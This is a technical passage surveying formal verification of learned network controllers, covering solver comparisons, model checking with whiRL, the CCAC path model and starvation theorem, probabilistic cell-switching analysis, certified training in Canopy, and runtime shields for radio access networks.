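The 70% proofs cover only about 4% of the possible combinations of the nine inputs. If the share of packets acknowledged ranges from 0 to 1, and the query leaves out equal amounts at both ends, the proofs cover only values from 0.15 to 0.85. They would then exclude every link that loses less than 15% of its packets, including most links in normal use.

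The violations may also be minor. With Aurora's usual step size, an action of 0.25 raises the sending rate by about 0.6%, and −0.25 lowers it by about the same amount. A reversal of that size would hardly matter in a single decision, but it could if repeated many times. Zangooei and colleagues do not report how large the reversals were.

### Differences between the solvers

No solver was best for every policy. Gurobi was the only one to resolve every query for the two-layer CMARS policies, but it timed out on some queries for the three-layer ones. On the three-layer policy with 15 levels, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi. On the three-layer policy with 30 levels, which mostly satisfied the properties, Alpha-Beta-CROWN resolved every query. Marabou could not analyse Pensieve because it does not support the way Pensieve's neural network separates its inputs.

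For the larger Pensieve network, about 60% of the resolved queries were answered by only one of the two remaining solvers, compared with about 35% for the smaller network. Running several solvers on the same queries is therefore worthwhile, and it is safe as long as each solver is sound, because one valid proof or counterexample is enough to resolve a query.

The comparison may be unfair to Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which is designed to use a GPU and had one in the competition. Zangooei and colleagues list only an ordinary processor for their experiments. They did adapt Alpha-Beta-CROWN to their queries, though, and found that it worked better when it split the input ranges instead of the neurons' states, and when it used the conditions on the outputs to tighten its bounds.

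### Properties from standards and properties from engineers

Like the property on Pensieve's bitrates, the rest of diffRL's properties come from engineers' expectations and not from a standard.

Aurora's property on acknowledgements has the closest link to a standard. Under RFC 9743, a sender should reduce its rate when loss is high, and Aurora's property also connects loss to the sending rate. But neither requirement implies the other. A controller that speeds up at every level of loss would satisfy the property, because it never switches from an increase to a decrease, but it would fail the RFC's criterion. A controller that slows down under heavy loss could still violate the property by switching from an increase to a decrease after a tiny change at low loss.

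A service-level agreement could provide a firmer requirement for CMARS, such as a minimum number of resource blocks for a slice when its signal is poor. Pensieve's properties reflect what viewers want.

A standard can supply a property of a single decision when it specifies an output exactly. Suppose a manufacturer replaced a phone's check of the A3 entering condition with a neural network. With the settings in the earlier example, the condition is met when a neighbouring cell is more than 4 dB stronger than the serving cell. One query would search for a lead above 4 dB that the network rejects, and another for a lead of 4 dB or less that it accepts. If both returned "unsat", the network would match the formula for those settings. But a single line of ordinary code could perform the same check, so there is little reason to train a network for it.

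Limits on a controller's actions are more promising. If an operator's policy allows an energy-saving xApp to switch off at most half of an antenna array, a query can check whether any input makes the xApp switch off more.

### Why a constant policy passes

A policy that always chooses the same action satisfies every one of diffRL's properties. If the action is always *c*, the outputs of the two copies differ by *c* − *c* = 0, which is below any positive tolerance. A CMARS policy that always gave every slice ten resource units would be perfectly robust, but its allocations would not depend on the signal or the traffic.

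Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge this and present the properties as safety checks for a policy that already earns high rewards, which a constant policy would not normally earn. This is a reasonable answer for conditions like those in training. But training rewards are little evidence of how a policy behaves in rare conditions, such as severe congestion, and a policy that performs well overall could still be almost constant under those conditions.

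To rule out constant policies, an engineer can add properties that require different decisions under different conditions. For example, Pensieve might have to choose at least 2,850 kbps when the buffer is full and throughput is high, and at most 750 kbps when the buffer is nearly empty and throughput is low. No constant policy can satisfy both. However, the engineer then has to choose the right bitrates and the threshold for each condition, and symbolic properties were supposed to avoid those choices.

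diffRL's approach also allows the second copy to be a different policy, such as a trusted baseline. The solver then looks for inputs on which the two policies choose very different actions. A constant policy would fail this check if the baseline's actions vary widely enough. But a learned policy that improves on the baseline will also differ from it, so an engineer still has to look at each disagreement and decide which policy was right.

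## Proving a property of the control loop over time

A proof about a single decision doesn't cover how that decision changes the network and therefore the controller's next measurements. Cutting the sending rate slightly on an idle link does little harm once, but a controller that makes the same cut at every decision will eventually leave the link almost unused. Most requirements on congestion control and service quality concern sequences of decisions. Full backoff takes many round trips. A slice that gets too few resource blocks may still meet its service-level agreement if the shortage lasts an instant, but may violate it if the shortage lasts a minute.

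Proving a property of a sequence of decisions requires a model of how each decision leads to the next. Model checking is a family of methods that search such a model for a sequence that breaks the property. In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) combined model checking with a neural network solver to check learned network controllers, mostly over one or two steps. Eliyahu and colleagues extended the method to longer sequences with whiRL, a tool they published in 2021.

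### States, transitions and runs

The state space is the set of all situations the model can represent. In whiRL, a state is one possible input to the neural network. For Aurora, this input consists of 30 numbers, three statistics for each of the last ten intervals. Each number can take any value in its range, so there are infinitely many states.

A run begins in one of the initial states. Eliyahu and colleagues let Aurora's runs begin in any state, because a congestion controller should work from any state that a sudden route change or new traffic might produce. Pensieve's runs begin once the player has downloaded one segment at the second-lowest bitrate.

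The transition relation, T(x, x′), is true when state x′ can follow state x. It must account for the controller's action and the network's response. Several states can usually follow the same one, since the queue may be empty or full when the controller raises the sending rate.

The engineer then defines the property by marking certain states. For a safety property, the engineer marks bad states, and a violation is a run that reaches one. For a liveness property, the engineer marks good states, and a violation is a run that continues forever without reaching one. whiRL searches for a liveness violation by looking for a loop. If a run returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, it can repeat the same steps forever. whiRL would miss a run that avoids the good states forever without repeating itself.

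Loops cannot occur in Pensieve because one of its inputs is the number of segments left in the video, which falls at every step. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore use bounded liveness, which requires the run to reach a good state within a set number of steps. The time limit *m* in the formula for full backoff serves the same purpose.

### Linking copies of the neural network

Bounded model checking covers only runs of up to *k* states. whiRL makes *k* copies of the neural network, one for each decision, and combines them into a single larger network. For a safety property, with I marking the initial states and B the bad ones, the solver looks for states that satisfy

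I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and [B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ)]

If the solver finds these states, they form a complete run that violates the property, which an engineer can read step by step. If the solver returns "unsat", no run of *k* states or fewer violates the property, but a longer one still might. For a liveness property, the last condition instead requires that no state is good and that the final state equals an earlier one.

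The computation needed rises steeply with the length of the run. In the worst case, the number of combinations of neuron states grows from 2ⁿ for one copy of a network with *n* ReLU neurons to 2^(tn) for *t* linked copies. Aurora's 48 neurons allow about 280 trillion combinations for one decision and about 10⁷² for five.

Aurora's sliding history makes the search smaller. At each step the oldest three statistics drop out and three new ones enter, so consecutive states share 27 of their 30 numbers. A run of five states therefore has 42 free numbers instead of 150. Loops have even fewer free numbers. A loop of two states has only six, because each statistic has to alternate between two values throughout the history.

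### What whiRL found

Eliyahu and colleagues wrote the properties themselves rather than taking them from a standard. For Aurora, "excellent conditions" means that every packet arrives and latency stays within 1% of its minimum for ten intervals. "Heavy loss" means that latency is equally low but at least half the packets are lost.

| Controller | Required behaviour | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
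| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the rate eventually changes | Liveness | No violation for *k* up to 10 |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the rate eventually rises | Liveness | Violated at *k* = 2 |
| Aurora | Under heavy loss, the rate falls at once | Safety | Violated at *k* = 1 |
| Aurora | Under heavy loss, the rate eventually falls | Liveness | No violation for *k* up to 8; timed out at 9 and 10 |
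| Pensieve | When downloads are fast, it eventually leaves the lowest bitrate | Bounded liveness | Violated for every *k* from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | When downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty, it eventually chooses the lowest bitrate | Bounded liveness | No violation for *k* from 2 to 8 |
| DeepRM | When the machines are full, it waits (two properties) | Safety | Both violated at *k* = 1 |
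| DeepRM | When capacity is free, it schedules a job (two properties) | Safety | One proved, one violated |

It isn't clear which of the last two DeepRM properties held. The proved property has the number of the one about five small jobs on half-busy machines, but the accompanying text describes a single large job on idle machines.

The violation at *k* = 2 shows why runs matter. In excellent conditions, Aurora kept lowering its rate until it reached the minimum and stayed there. Because the state does not include the rate, a loop of only two states can represent a rate that keeps falling. Pensieve had a similar fault. Its counterexamples are videos of 12 to 36 seconds in which every segment after the first arrives at the lowest bitrate, although the connection could have carried a higher one. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the training reward was responsible, because it penalises interrupted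 playback heavily and gives too little incentive to use spare capacity.

More training did not remove the faults. Aurora already satisfied two of the four properties after the first of seven training episodes, and it violated the other two throughout. All these results apply to versions of the systems that Eliyahu and colleagues adapted for verification. Some of the original systems have hand-written checks that override a poor decision, and an engineer could include these checks in the transition relation.

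Solver time limits this method to a small part of a real connection. Queries checking that Aurora's rate eventually falls under heavy loss took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. At nine steps, the solver reached its 24-hour limit. Nine steps cover less than a second of a connection with a 100-millisecond round trip and one decision per round trip.

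### Proofs for runs of any length

Amir and colleagues addressed this limit in whiRL 2.0, also published in 2021, with a method called k-induction. Suppose a solver shows that Aurora must lower its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions under heavy loss, whatever happened beforehand. An endless run under heavy loss without a decrease would contain five consecutive decisions that break this rule, so it is impossible. One query about five decisions is therefore enough to prove the property for connections of any length.

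For a safety property, k-induction has two parts. Bounded model checking first shows that no run reaches a bad state in its first *k* steps. A second query then shows that *k* acceptable states in a row are never followed by a bad one. This query must cover sequences that start in any state, even one that no real run reaches, so it may return a sequence that could never happen. In that case whiRL 2.0 increases *k* and tries again, alternating between searches for a proof and searches for a violation.

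Amir and colleagues used this method to prove two liveness properties of Aurora for runs of unlimited length. The first is that the sending rate eventually rises in excellent conditions, and its proof took a few seconds with *k* = 2. The second is that the rate eventually falls under heavy loss, and its proof took about four and a half hours with *k* = 5.

The proof that the rate eventually rises conflicts with the earlier counterexample. The counterexample is a loop of two states without an increase, and the proof rules out two such states in a row. The two results cannot both be true for the same weights and thresholds. Amir and colleagues say that the first version of whiRL could not verify the property, but they do not discuss the counterexample. The two studies may have used differently trained copies of Aurora. Neither result therefore applies to Aurora in general.

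In whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues proved that Pensieve responds properly to slow downloads, but only in a narrow sense. The proof assumes that each segment takes between 4 and 15 seconds to arrive, in steps of 0.1 seconds, and that all eight recent downloads take the same time. It therefore does not cover a connection on which one segment takes five seconds and the next takes nine. It also rules out only the highest of the six bitrates as a response.

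Another way to cover runs of any length is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every transition preserves. Suppose a radio cell starts with no users and accepts a new one only if it is serving fewer than five. We can show that it will never serve more than five without following a run. Useful invariants are hard to find, and no algorithm can find one in every case.

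whiRL 2.0 helps by searching for the point at which a behaviour changes. Suppose an engineer wants to know how heavy loss must be before Aurora always slows down, considering sending ratios of up to 9. The tool first tests the range from 5 to 9. If it finds an input in that range for which Aurora does not slow down, it tries 7 to 9, and otherwise it tries 3 to 9. It stops once it has located the boundary to within 1, which is fairly coarse, since ratios of 2 and 3 correspond to losing 50% and 67% of packets. Each of these queries also concerns a single decision. To prove something about a run, the engineer still has to show that the measurements stay within the range.

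Solvers have become faster since 2021, and whiRL can use others in place of Marabou. The newer diffRL, however, examines pairs of single decisions, not sequences of decisions over time.

### The environment model as the weak point

These proofs use an exact or nearly exact model of the neural network, but they rely on assumptions about the communication network around it. whiRL's model of Aurora requires little more than that old measurements move along by one place, and it lets the new measurements take any values that the property allows. Like the loose model of loss for full backoff, this can produce false alarms but not false proofs. If a model leaves out something real networks do, however, the tool may prove a property that fails in use.

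whiRL's loose model also limits what an engineer can ask. It contains no link, capacity or queue, so it cannot express a requirement that a sender use at least half of the available capacity. A detailed simulator contains all of these but produces only one run at a time, and its designers have to decide how often each kind of delay occurs.

In *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior*, Arun, Arashloo and colleagues (2021) present CCAC, a tool that describes a network path by constraints on what the path may do, without probabilities. Their reasons for leaving out probabilities are that nobody knows how delays on the internet are distributed, that many of the mechanisms that cause them are not random, and that averages hide the worst paths.

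### How CCAC describes a path

CCAC models the network path as a link with average capacity *C*, a limited queue, and a component that can delay packets in any pattern by up to *D* seconds. This component represents delays not caused by congestion, known as jitter. For example, Wi-Fi equipment may collect several packets and send them together, or an operating system may be busy with another program when an acknowledgement arrives.

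The main constraint concerns S(t), the amount of data the path has delivered by time *t*. If the sender always keeps the link busy, it is

C × (t − D) ≤ S(t) ≤ C × t

If a link carries 100 packets per round trip and *D* is one round trip, the path must have delivered between 400 and 500 packets after five round trips, whether smoothly or in bursts. Further constraints cover idle periods and allow the path to drop packets only when the queue is full.

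The engineer writes the congestion control algorithm as logical formulas and adds a question, such as whether the sender can use less than half of the link. Z3, a general-purpose solver, then searches every behaviour that the constraints permit. To keep the search manageable, CCAC divides each round trip into only one to three time steps. This adds behaviours but never removes any, so a proof remains valid, but a person has to check that each counterexample makes sense.

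CCAC leaves out some real paths. One element may release bursts of packets too large for the next element's queue, so packets are lost whatever the sender does. Arun and colleagues exclude this case because no algorithm could handle it, although they acknowledge that such paths can exist on the internet. They also exclude out-of-order packets and keep the link's capacity constant during each query. To cover changing capacity or unlimited time, the engineer has to combine several proved results by hand.

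### What CCAC found in hand-written algorithms

CCAC found an unexpected weakness in AIMD, the simple, decades-old rule behind Reno. AIMD limits how much unacknowledged data a sender can have in transit. It raises this limit, called the window, by a fixed amount each round trip and halves it after a loss. When the queue can hold twice as much data as the link, packets can be lost even if the window is no larger than what the link alone can hold. In the textbook account, loss begins only when the window exceeds what the link and queue can hold together, which here is three times as much.

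In the counterexample, the sender detects lost packets in two batches. It halves its window after the first batch but not after the second, because both belong to the same round of data. It responds to the second batch by sending a burst of new packets, which overflows the queue again. The sender may then halve its window twice in quick succession and use as little as 50% of the link's capacity.

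A counterexample from a model with only a few constraints can reveal a fault that matters on real networks. BBR looks for spare capacity by sending faster for one round trip in every eight. CCAC found a pattern of delays that prevents this test from detecting available capacity. Arun and colleagues studied the counterexample and worked out a correction, and Facebook independently adopted the same one. Arun writes in *"Solving" Congestion Control* that Meta now uses the modified BBR for a large majority of its user-facing traffic.

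### Starvation between two senders

CCAC models one sender at a time, but RFC 9743 also requires assessing whether an algorithm could starve other traffic. In *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (2022), Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan extended a simplified version of the CCAC model to two senders that share a link and run the same algorithm. They studied algorithms that keep delay low by reacting to it, as BBR does, instead of waiting for a full queue to drop packets.

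Most of these algorithms settle into a narrow range of delays on a steady link. Let δ be the greatest width of that range. The theorem applies to any deterministic algorithm of this kind that uses at least a fixed share of the link, even 1%. If jitter can exceed 2δ, then for any ratio *s*, however large, some pattern of delays gives one of two senders at least *s* times the other's throughput.

Vegas, an older algorithm, adjusts its sending rate to keep a fixed number of its own packets in the queue, such as four. Four packets of 1,500 bytes contain 48,000 bits, which take 0.5 milliseconds to send at 96 Mbps and 0.05 milliseconds at 960 Mbps. An error of 0.45 milliseconds in measured delay can therefore change the sending rate tenfold. If two senders experience different jitter, one may send as if the link were slow and the other as if it were fast, and neither would detect an error to correct.

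Jitter of this size is common. Arun and colleagues cite a few milliseconds from operating systems and tens of milliseconds from Wi-Fi. On a path with a minimum round trip of 100 milliseconds, PCC Vivace settles into a delay range about 5 milliseconds wide, so the theorem applies once jitter exceeds 10 milliseconds. In tests on an emulated link, Arun and colleagues produced throughput ratios of about ten to one with BBR, Copa and PCC Vivace.

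None of these algorithms can therefore satisfy the property "no sender ever starves another, whatever the jitter", so a useful property about starvation has to include a limit on jitter. The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to let delay vary by at least half the jitter the designer expects. Another possibility is an algorithm that keeps delay low without settling into a narrow range. Arun (2022) points out in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* that the proof does not rule this out.

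Later researchers have tried to design algorithms with proofs from the start. In *Towards provably performant congestion control*, Agarwal, Arun and colleagues identify the actions any well-performing algorithm must take and how much information is enough for it to choose its rate. In *FRCC*, Agarwal, Arun and Seshan present what they call the first algorithm that provably limits unfairness when there is jitter. They trace starvation to the way algorithms infer a fair rate from a noisy signal. They say this also affects Reno, which infers the rate from loss.

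### Applying a path model to a learned controller

The three algorithms in the CCAC study (AIMD, BBR and Copa) are hand-written. The later results that Arun lists are about algorithms written by people or designed by a search tool called CCmatic, not trained neural networks.

In principle, an engineer could put Aurora into CCAC's model, because linear inequalities can describe a ReLU network. But Aurora also multiplies its current rate by a factor that depends on the neural network's output, and it divides packets sent by packets acknowledged. Multiplying or dividing two unknowns makes a query much harder to solve, and Arun and colleagues avoided it, in Copa's case by using a table of precomputed values. The query would also need a copy of the neural network for every decision, as in whiRL, as well as the constraints on the path.

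The starvation theorem requires no such query, because it does not depend on how an algorithm was made. It would apply to a deterministic version of Aurora that settled into a narrow range of delays. Aurora's reward penalises latency heavily, so training might well produce that behaviour, but someone would have to show this for a particular set of weights. The theorem does not cover the version that draws its actions at random, though randomness alone is no evidence that it shares capacity fairly.

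### Cell switching as a probabilistic model

A worst-case model shows what can happen but not how often, and an operator deciding when to switch cells off may need to know both. In *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification* (2024), Metere, Ye and colleagues used the probabilistic model checker PRISM. It calculates the probability of an event from a model in which each transition has a rate. A transition with rate λ happens within *t* units of time with probability 1 − e^(−λt).

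The network has three cells and nine users at fixed positions. A cell uses 1 unit of power when operating and 0.01 on standby. In the base configuration, each cell can serve up to five users. Each user is on for 100 units of time on average and then off for 10. A user who switches on joins an operating cell with room if one is in range, and otherwise wakes a cell from standby. If neither is possible, the user gets no service. A cell goes to standby when it has nobody to serve.

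PRISM calculated that an average of 2.27 cells operate at any time, which uses about 24% less power than keeping all three on. But users 4 and 7 may have to wait to connect, because only cell 3 is in their range, and it covers six users but can serve only five. If user 4 switches on when the cell is full, one of the five connected users has to leave first. Each stays for 100 time units on average, so one leaves about every 20 time units. In the worst starting state, user 4 has only about a 50% probability of connecting within 20 time units. Users other than 4 and 7 have at least a 97% probability of connecting within 4 time units.

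| Configuration | Power | User 4's connection |
|---|---|---|
| Base: five users per cell | 2.27 cells operating on average | About 50% within 20 units |
| Six users per cell | Cell 1 almost always on standby | Very likely within 4 units |
| Four users per cell | Second highest; all cells on most of the time | Among the two worst results |
| User 3 in range of cell 1 only | Highest; all cells on nearly all the time | Very likely within 4 units |

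Availability therefore becomes good once a cell can serve everyone in its range. The operator can achieve this by adding capacity, which also means cell 1 doesn't have to run, or by moving a user to another cell, which keeps all three cells running. This kind of result suits a service-level agreement that specifies what share of users must connect within a given time.

Metere and colleagues acknowledge that their model is much simpler than a real network, and they describe their models as unsuitable for use as controlling xApps. Users in the model do not move, and every cell in range provides a good enough signal. The calculation also grows quickly as users are added. Each user can be on or off, and connected to one of three cells or to none, so each one multiplies the number of combinations by up to eight. Nine users give up to about 134 million. PRISM can instead estimate probabilities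 from many simulated runs, but this gives approximate answers and does not suit questions about long-run averages.

The model contains no learned controller either. Metere and colleagues assume that an xApp can learn how likely users are to switch on or off, and they put those rates directly into PRISM. They argue that such predictions improve cell switching, but all six configurations they tested use the same hand-written policy, so the results do not compare a learned policy with a fixed one. The model also treats users as independent, so the calculated probabilities would be far too optimistic if thousands of phones became active together, as may happen at the end of a football match.

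### When a real path breaks an assumption

A proven guarantee can depend heavily on one assumption, as it does for Copa, a hand-written algorithm that Meta uses for live video streaming. Copa treats rising delay as a sign of a growing queue, so jitter can make it slow down unnecessarily. Arun and colleagues proved that Copa always uses at least 50% of the link if the path has one element that adds jitter. When they allowed several such elements in sequence, CCAC found a run in which throughput was close to zero.

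The proof for one element is still correct, but it may not apply to an ordinary home connection, where the Wi-Fi router may hold packets to send them in groups and the laptop's operating system may delay the acknowledgements. An operator that relied on the proof would expect at least 50 Mbps from a 100 Mbps link, but some users might get almost nothing. Tests on a path with a single source of jitter would not reveal the problem.

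The Aurora proofs depend on an even narrower assumption, because they count conditions as excellent only when latency stays within 1% of its minimum. On a path with a 40-millisecond round trip, that is 0.4 milliseconds. If jitter raises the average latency by 2 milliseconds, the ratio is 1.05 and the condition is false. Aurora might still raise its rate on such a path, but the proof no longer guarantees it. An engineer can widen the limit to 10% and run the query again, though the wider range may contain a counterexample or take too long to search. Measuring jitter on the intended network first would help the engineer choose the limit.

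## Enforcing a property in training and at run time

A solver can find a counterexample, but it does not repair the controller. A neural network has no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct, and retraining on the same reward may reproduce the fault. The engineer can instead make the property part of the training reward, or leave the network unchanged and check each action before it takes effect.

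### Orca and its properties

Canopy adds the property to the reward. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) described the method in a preprint under its earlier name, *C3*. It became Canopy for the EuroSys conference in 2026, and the results may differ between the two versions.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to Orca, a learned congestion controller built on top of CUBIC. CUBIC keeps adjusting the window, the limit on unacknowledged data in transit. At regular intervals, Orca's neural network outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1, which rescales CUBIC's choice:

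new window = 2^(2a) × CUBIC's window

The neural network can therefore cut the window to a quarter of CUBIC's value or quadruple it. In one test, delay was low and CUBIC's value was above 100 packets, but Orca repeatedly reduced the window to below 50 and left capacity unused. In another, random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay kept the window small when it should have grown.

Yang and colleagues wrote one property for each fault. Let *W*ᵢ be the window after decision *i*, and let *d* be the queueing delay on a scale from 0 to 1. The performance property has two parts:

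- If *d* was between 0.75 and 1 in all of the last *k* steps, then Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁ ≤ 0.
- If *d* was between 0 and 0.25 in all of the last *k* steps, then Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁ ≥ 0.

The robustness property limits the effect of measurement errors. For measurements *s* and every error η between −0.05 and 0.05,

|W(s × (1 + η)) − W(s)| ≤ 0.01 × W(s)

An error of 5% may therefore change the window by at most 1%. A window that never changed would satisfy both properties, but it would score poorly on Orca's original reward, which remains part of the training.

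### Turning a proof attempt into a reward

Abstract interpretation runs a program on a whole set of values at once. Canopy uses boxes, which give each input a lowest and a highest value, and calculates the possible outputs by interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation.

Each training step includes the following calculation:

1. Take the current measurements, but replace the recent queueing delays with the whole range in the property, such as 0.75 to 1.
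2. Split that range into five pieces, which makes the bounds tighter, and pass each piece through the neural network.
3. Use Orca's formula to convert the range of outputs into a range of changes in the window.
4. Score each piece by the share of its range that the property allows.

Suppose the last window was 100 packets, CUBIC again suggests 100, and the outputs for one piece lie between −0.6 and 0.1. The new window then lies between 44 and 115 packets. When delay is high, the window must not exceed 100 packets. About 79% of the range meets this limit, so the piece scores 0.79. If the whole range met it, the piece would score 1, which would prove that the property holds for that piece.

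The training reward combines the average score with Orca's original reward:

(1 − λ) × original reward + λ × score

Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.25 in their main tests. A result of only "proved" or "not proved" would provide little training signal, because an untrained controller nearly always fails. The score is more informative, but it is still zero whenever the entire range is unacceptable, whether by one packet or a hundred.

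Orca's original reward did not lead to the property by itself. As training raised that reward, Orca's score on the performance property fell.

### How much Canopy certified

Yang and colleagues tested the controllers on 22 traces, each specifying how a link's capacity varies. They constructed 18 with sudden, frequent changes and took four from real networks, including those of AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. At every step, the verifier split the delay range into 50 pieces and tried to prove the property for each. The ranges reported below cover both kinds of trace and two queue sizes.

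| Case | Pieces proved, Orca | Pieces proved, Canopy | Steps with all 50 proved, Canopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High delay: the window must not grow | 24–44% | 54–69% | 50–66% |
| Low delay: the window must not shrink | 14–43% | 67–75% | 62–71% |

A separate controller trained for robustness had all 50 pieces proved in 44 to 70% of steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca.

Training against the property helped, but a large minority of steps still lacked a complete proof. Some of those steps may be harmless, because interval arithmetic can include changes that the controller would never make. Each proof varies only the queueing delay and keeps throughput, loss and the other inputs at the values measured at that step, so a different loss rate with the same delay would need another proof. The percentages therefore describe the situations in these 22 traces, although Yang and colleagues say that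 the proofs cover a substantial fraction of the input space. The proofs also do not cover the changes that CUBIC makes to the window between Orca's decisions.

### The cost in performance and training time

On real-world traces with large queues, Canopy used on average 7.5% less of the available capacity than Orca, because it waited for the queue to drain before speeding up. With small queues, it used up to 5% more. Its 95th-percentile delays were 7% to 78% lower across all groups of traces. With random errors of up to 5% in the delay measurements, Orca lost as much as 18% of its utilisation, while the controller trained for robustness lost at most 2%.

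Raising λ, the weight given to the property, from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delays by a further 42% but reduced utilisation by about 10%. Canopy also trained more slowly than Orca, at 6.2 epochs per second with five pieces and 3.4 with ten, compared with 29.6 for Orca.

Canopy cannot yet train for properties of sequences of decisions, such as full backoff, because these properties require a model of the environment. An engineer could instead have it train for a related property of a single decision, for instance that the window must at least halve after ten intervals with 30% loss, but would have to choose those numbers.

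### How a shield works

If an engineer can't prove a property of a controller, a shield may still enforce it by replacing forbidden actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Their shield can either give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or correct an unsafe choice afterwards. Either way, the shield should forbid an action only if it could lead to a violation.

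A shield has to look ahead because its actions can take time to have an effect. Suppose a cell can serve five users, at most one new user arrives each second, and a neighbouring cell takes three seconds to wake from standby. If the neighbour is still asleep when the cell has three users, the shield must wake it immediately, because the cell could have six users by the time the neighbour is available. Waiting another second could leave the sixth user without service.

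Alshiekh and colleagues calculate these decisions in advance by solving a game. The environment can make any move its model allows, and the shield chooses actions so that no sequence of moves can force a violation. Solving the game doesn't involve the neural network, so a shield can protect a policy that is too large to verify, both during training and in use.

The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real environment can do. If two users can arrive in the same second, the shield in the example wakes the neighbour too late. A shield built from a model that allows for two arrivals would wake the neighbour sooner but use more energy.

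### Ericsson's comparison with safe baselines

Ericsson researchers tried two very different shields for antenna tilt in 2020 and 2021. Tilting an antenna down strengthens the signal near the mast and reduces interference with other cells, but can leave distant users without coverage. A reinforcement learning agent that tries tilt angles on a live network could therefore cut people off while it learns. Both studies used a simulated city with 21 cells and 2,000 users.

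In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (2020), Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues define an action as safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline known to perform acceptably. Their main baseline was a set of hand-written rules already in use for antenna tilt. They tried two ways of choosing between the agent and the baseline.

One shield uses a separate neural network to predict coverage, capacity and signal quality after each proposed action, then carries out the action with the best prediction. The other picks the baseline's action with probability *k*, which starts near 1 and falls by a fixed amount (0.1 in the main tests) each time the agent's recent rewards match or exceed its earlier ones.

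Unshielded agents began training with much worse coverage than the baseline. Agents with either shield stayed close to the baseline at first and usually overtook it later. But neither shield guarantees safety, because the predictions can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and once *k* reaches zero, the agent controls the antenna unchecked. The method also requires a safe baseline, which a new kind of network may not have.

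*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020), a related Ericsson study, used the baseline only during training. It trained a policy on records of the baseline's decisions and made the policy copy the baseline wherever the records contained too few similar cases. The policy outperformed the hand-written rules on average, but its results, especially for the worst cell, depended heavily on how many similar cases were considered enough. The published formula for counting similar cases adds up their distances from the current state, so taken literally, it would give an unfamiliar state a higher count than a familiar one.

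### Ericsson's temporal-logic shield

In *Safe RAN control*, Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021) let an operator write requirements as temporal logic formulas. Nobody had an exact model of how antenna tilt affects the network, so they estimated one from the agent's experience in the simulator. Their tool keeps only the measurements used in the formula, divides each into a few bands, and estimates how likely each action is to move the network from one combination of bands to another. It then searches this model for runs that violate the formula. The shield blocks an action if its probability of leading to such a run is 10% or more.

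For one formula, the share of safe states rose from 76% without the shield to 81.6% with it, and total reward rose by 68.5%. In another comparison, the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639.

A shield of the kind Alshiekh and colleagues describe would prevent all unsafe states if its model were correct. Ericsson's shield permits some risk by design. If each permitted action had an independent 9% chance of leading to a violation, the chance of at least one violation in ten actions would be about 61%. Its estimated model may also be inaccurate, and Nikou and colleagues left safety guarantees based on confidence in the model to future work.

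The formulas also differ from their descriptions. Nikou and colleagues say one means that interference levels, coverage and quality never degrade together. The formula is stricter, because it requires all three to be good all the time. Another is supposed to mean that the antenna never sends its signal too far into neighbouring areas, but the formula only requires that it eventually stop doing so. An operator who chose a formula by its description would get a different shield than expected.

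If a formula cannot be satisfied from any state in the model, the user has to change or relax it (Nikou and Orlić, 2021, *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control*). An operator may lower its own coverage target, but it cannot relax a mandatory clause in a standard and still claim conformance.

### The decision-tree verifier

In October 2025, Soundrarajan and colleagues proposed a decision tree for O-RAN slicing that predicts a user's slice from the user's measurements. The tree gives a weaker kind of assurance. The operator already knows the right slice, so a wrong prediction suggests that the measurements no longer resemble those in training.

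The tree's accuracy was 82% for an agent trained to maximise bitrate and 91% for one trained to keep queues short, so a single alarm is weak evidence of a problem. If the tree checked ten users each time the agent acted, every 250 milliseconds, it would make about seven wrong predictions a second for the first agent, even when nothing was wrong. An operator would have to look for a rise in the error rate over time.

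The tree checks whether behaviour is consistent with what was learned in training, not whether it meets a standard or a service-level agreement. If the agent had starved a slice throughout training, the tree would classify a starved slice as normal. Its inputs are a user's bitrate, packet count and queue, not the agent's action, so it can detect a bad decision only from later measurements, after users have already experienced the effect.

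### VeriRAN's recorded verdicts

*Poster: VeriRAN* (Basaran and Dressler, 2026) describes a controller that divides a cell's capacity once per second among mobile broadband, urgent low-latency traffic and AI traffic. One agent proposes shares based on radio conditions and another based on service quality. The controller combines the two proposals, and a shield checks the resulting action and approves, adjusts or replaces it. The system records each final action with the shield's verdict and an explanation, so an operator can later find out why a slice received its share.

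The shield applies a few simple rules:

- Broadband, urgent traffic and AI traffic get at least 20%, 25% and 10% of capacity. The minimum for urgent traffic rises to 40% under stress.
- No share may change by more than 20 percentage points in one step.
- If measurements are out of date, an attack alarm is active or conditions are very unusual, the shield ignores the proposal and moves towards fixed shares of 28%, 55% and 17%.

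In tests with simulated radio data, urgent traffic missed its service target 0.40% of the time with the shield and 1.66% without it. The shield reduced throughput by about 2%. Some violations remained, although Basaran and Dressler claim in their introduction that the shield eliminates them. One reason may be that the shield controls shares of capacity, and a slice with its full minimum share can still miss a latency target when the signal is poor.

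Basaran and Dressler chose the minimum shares themselves, not from a standard. They describe both agents as feedback controllers, so the poster doesn't show how the shield would work with a neural network, although the same rules could check one.

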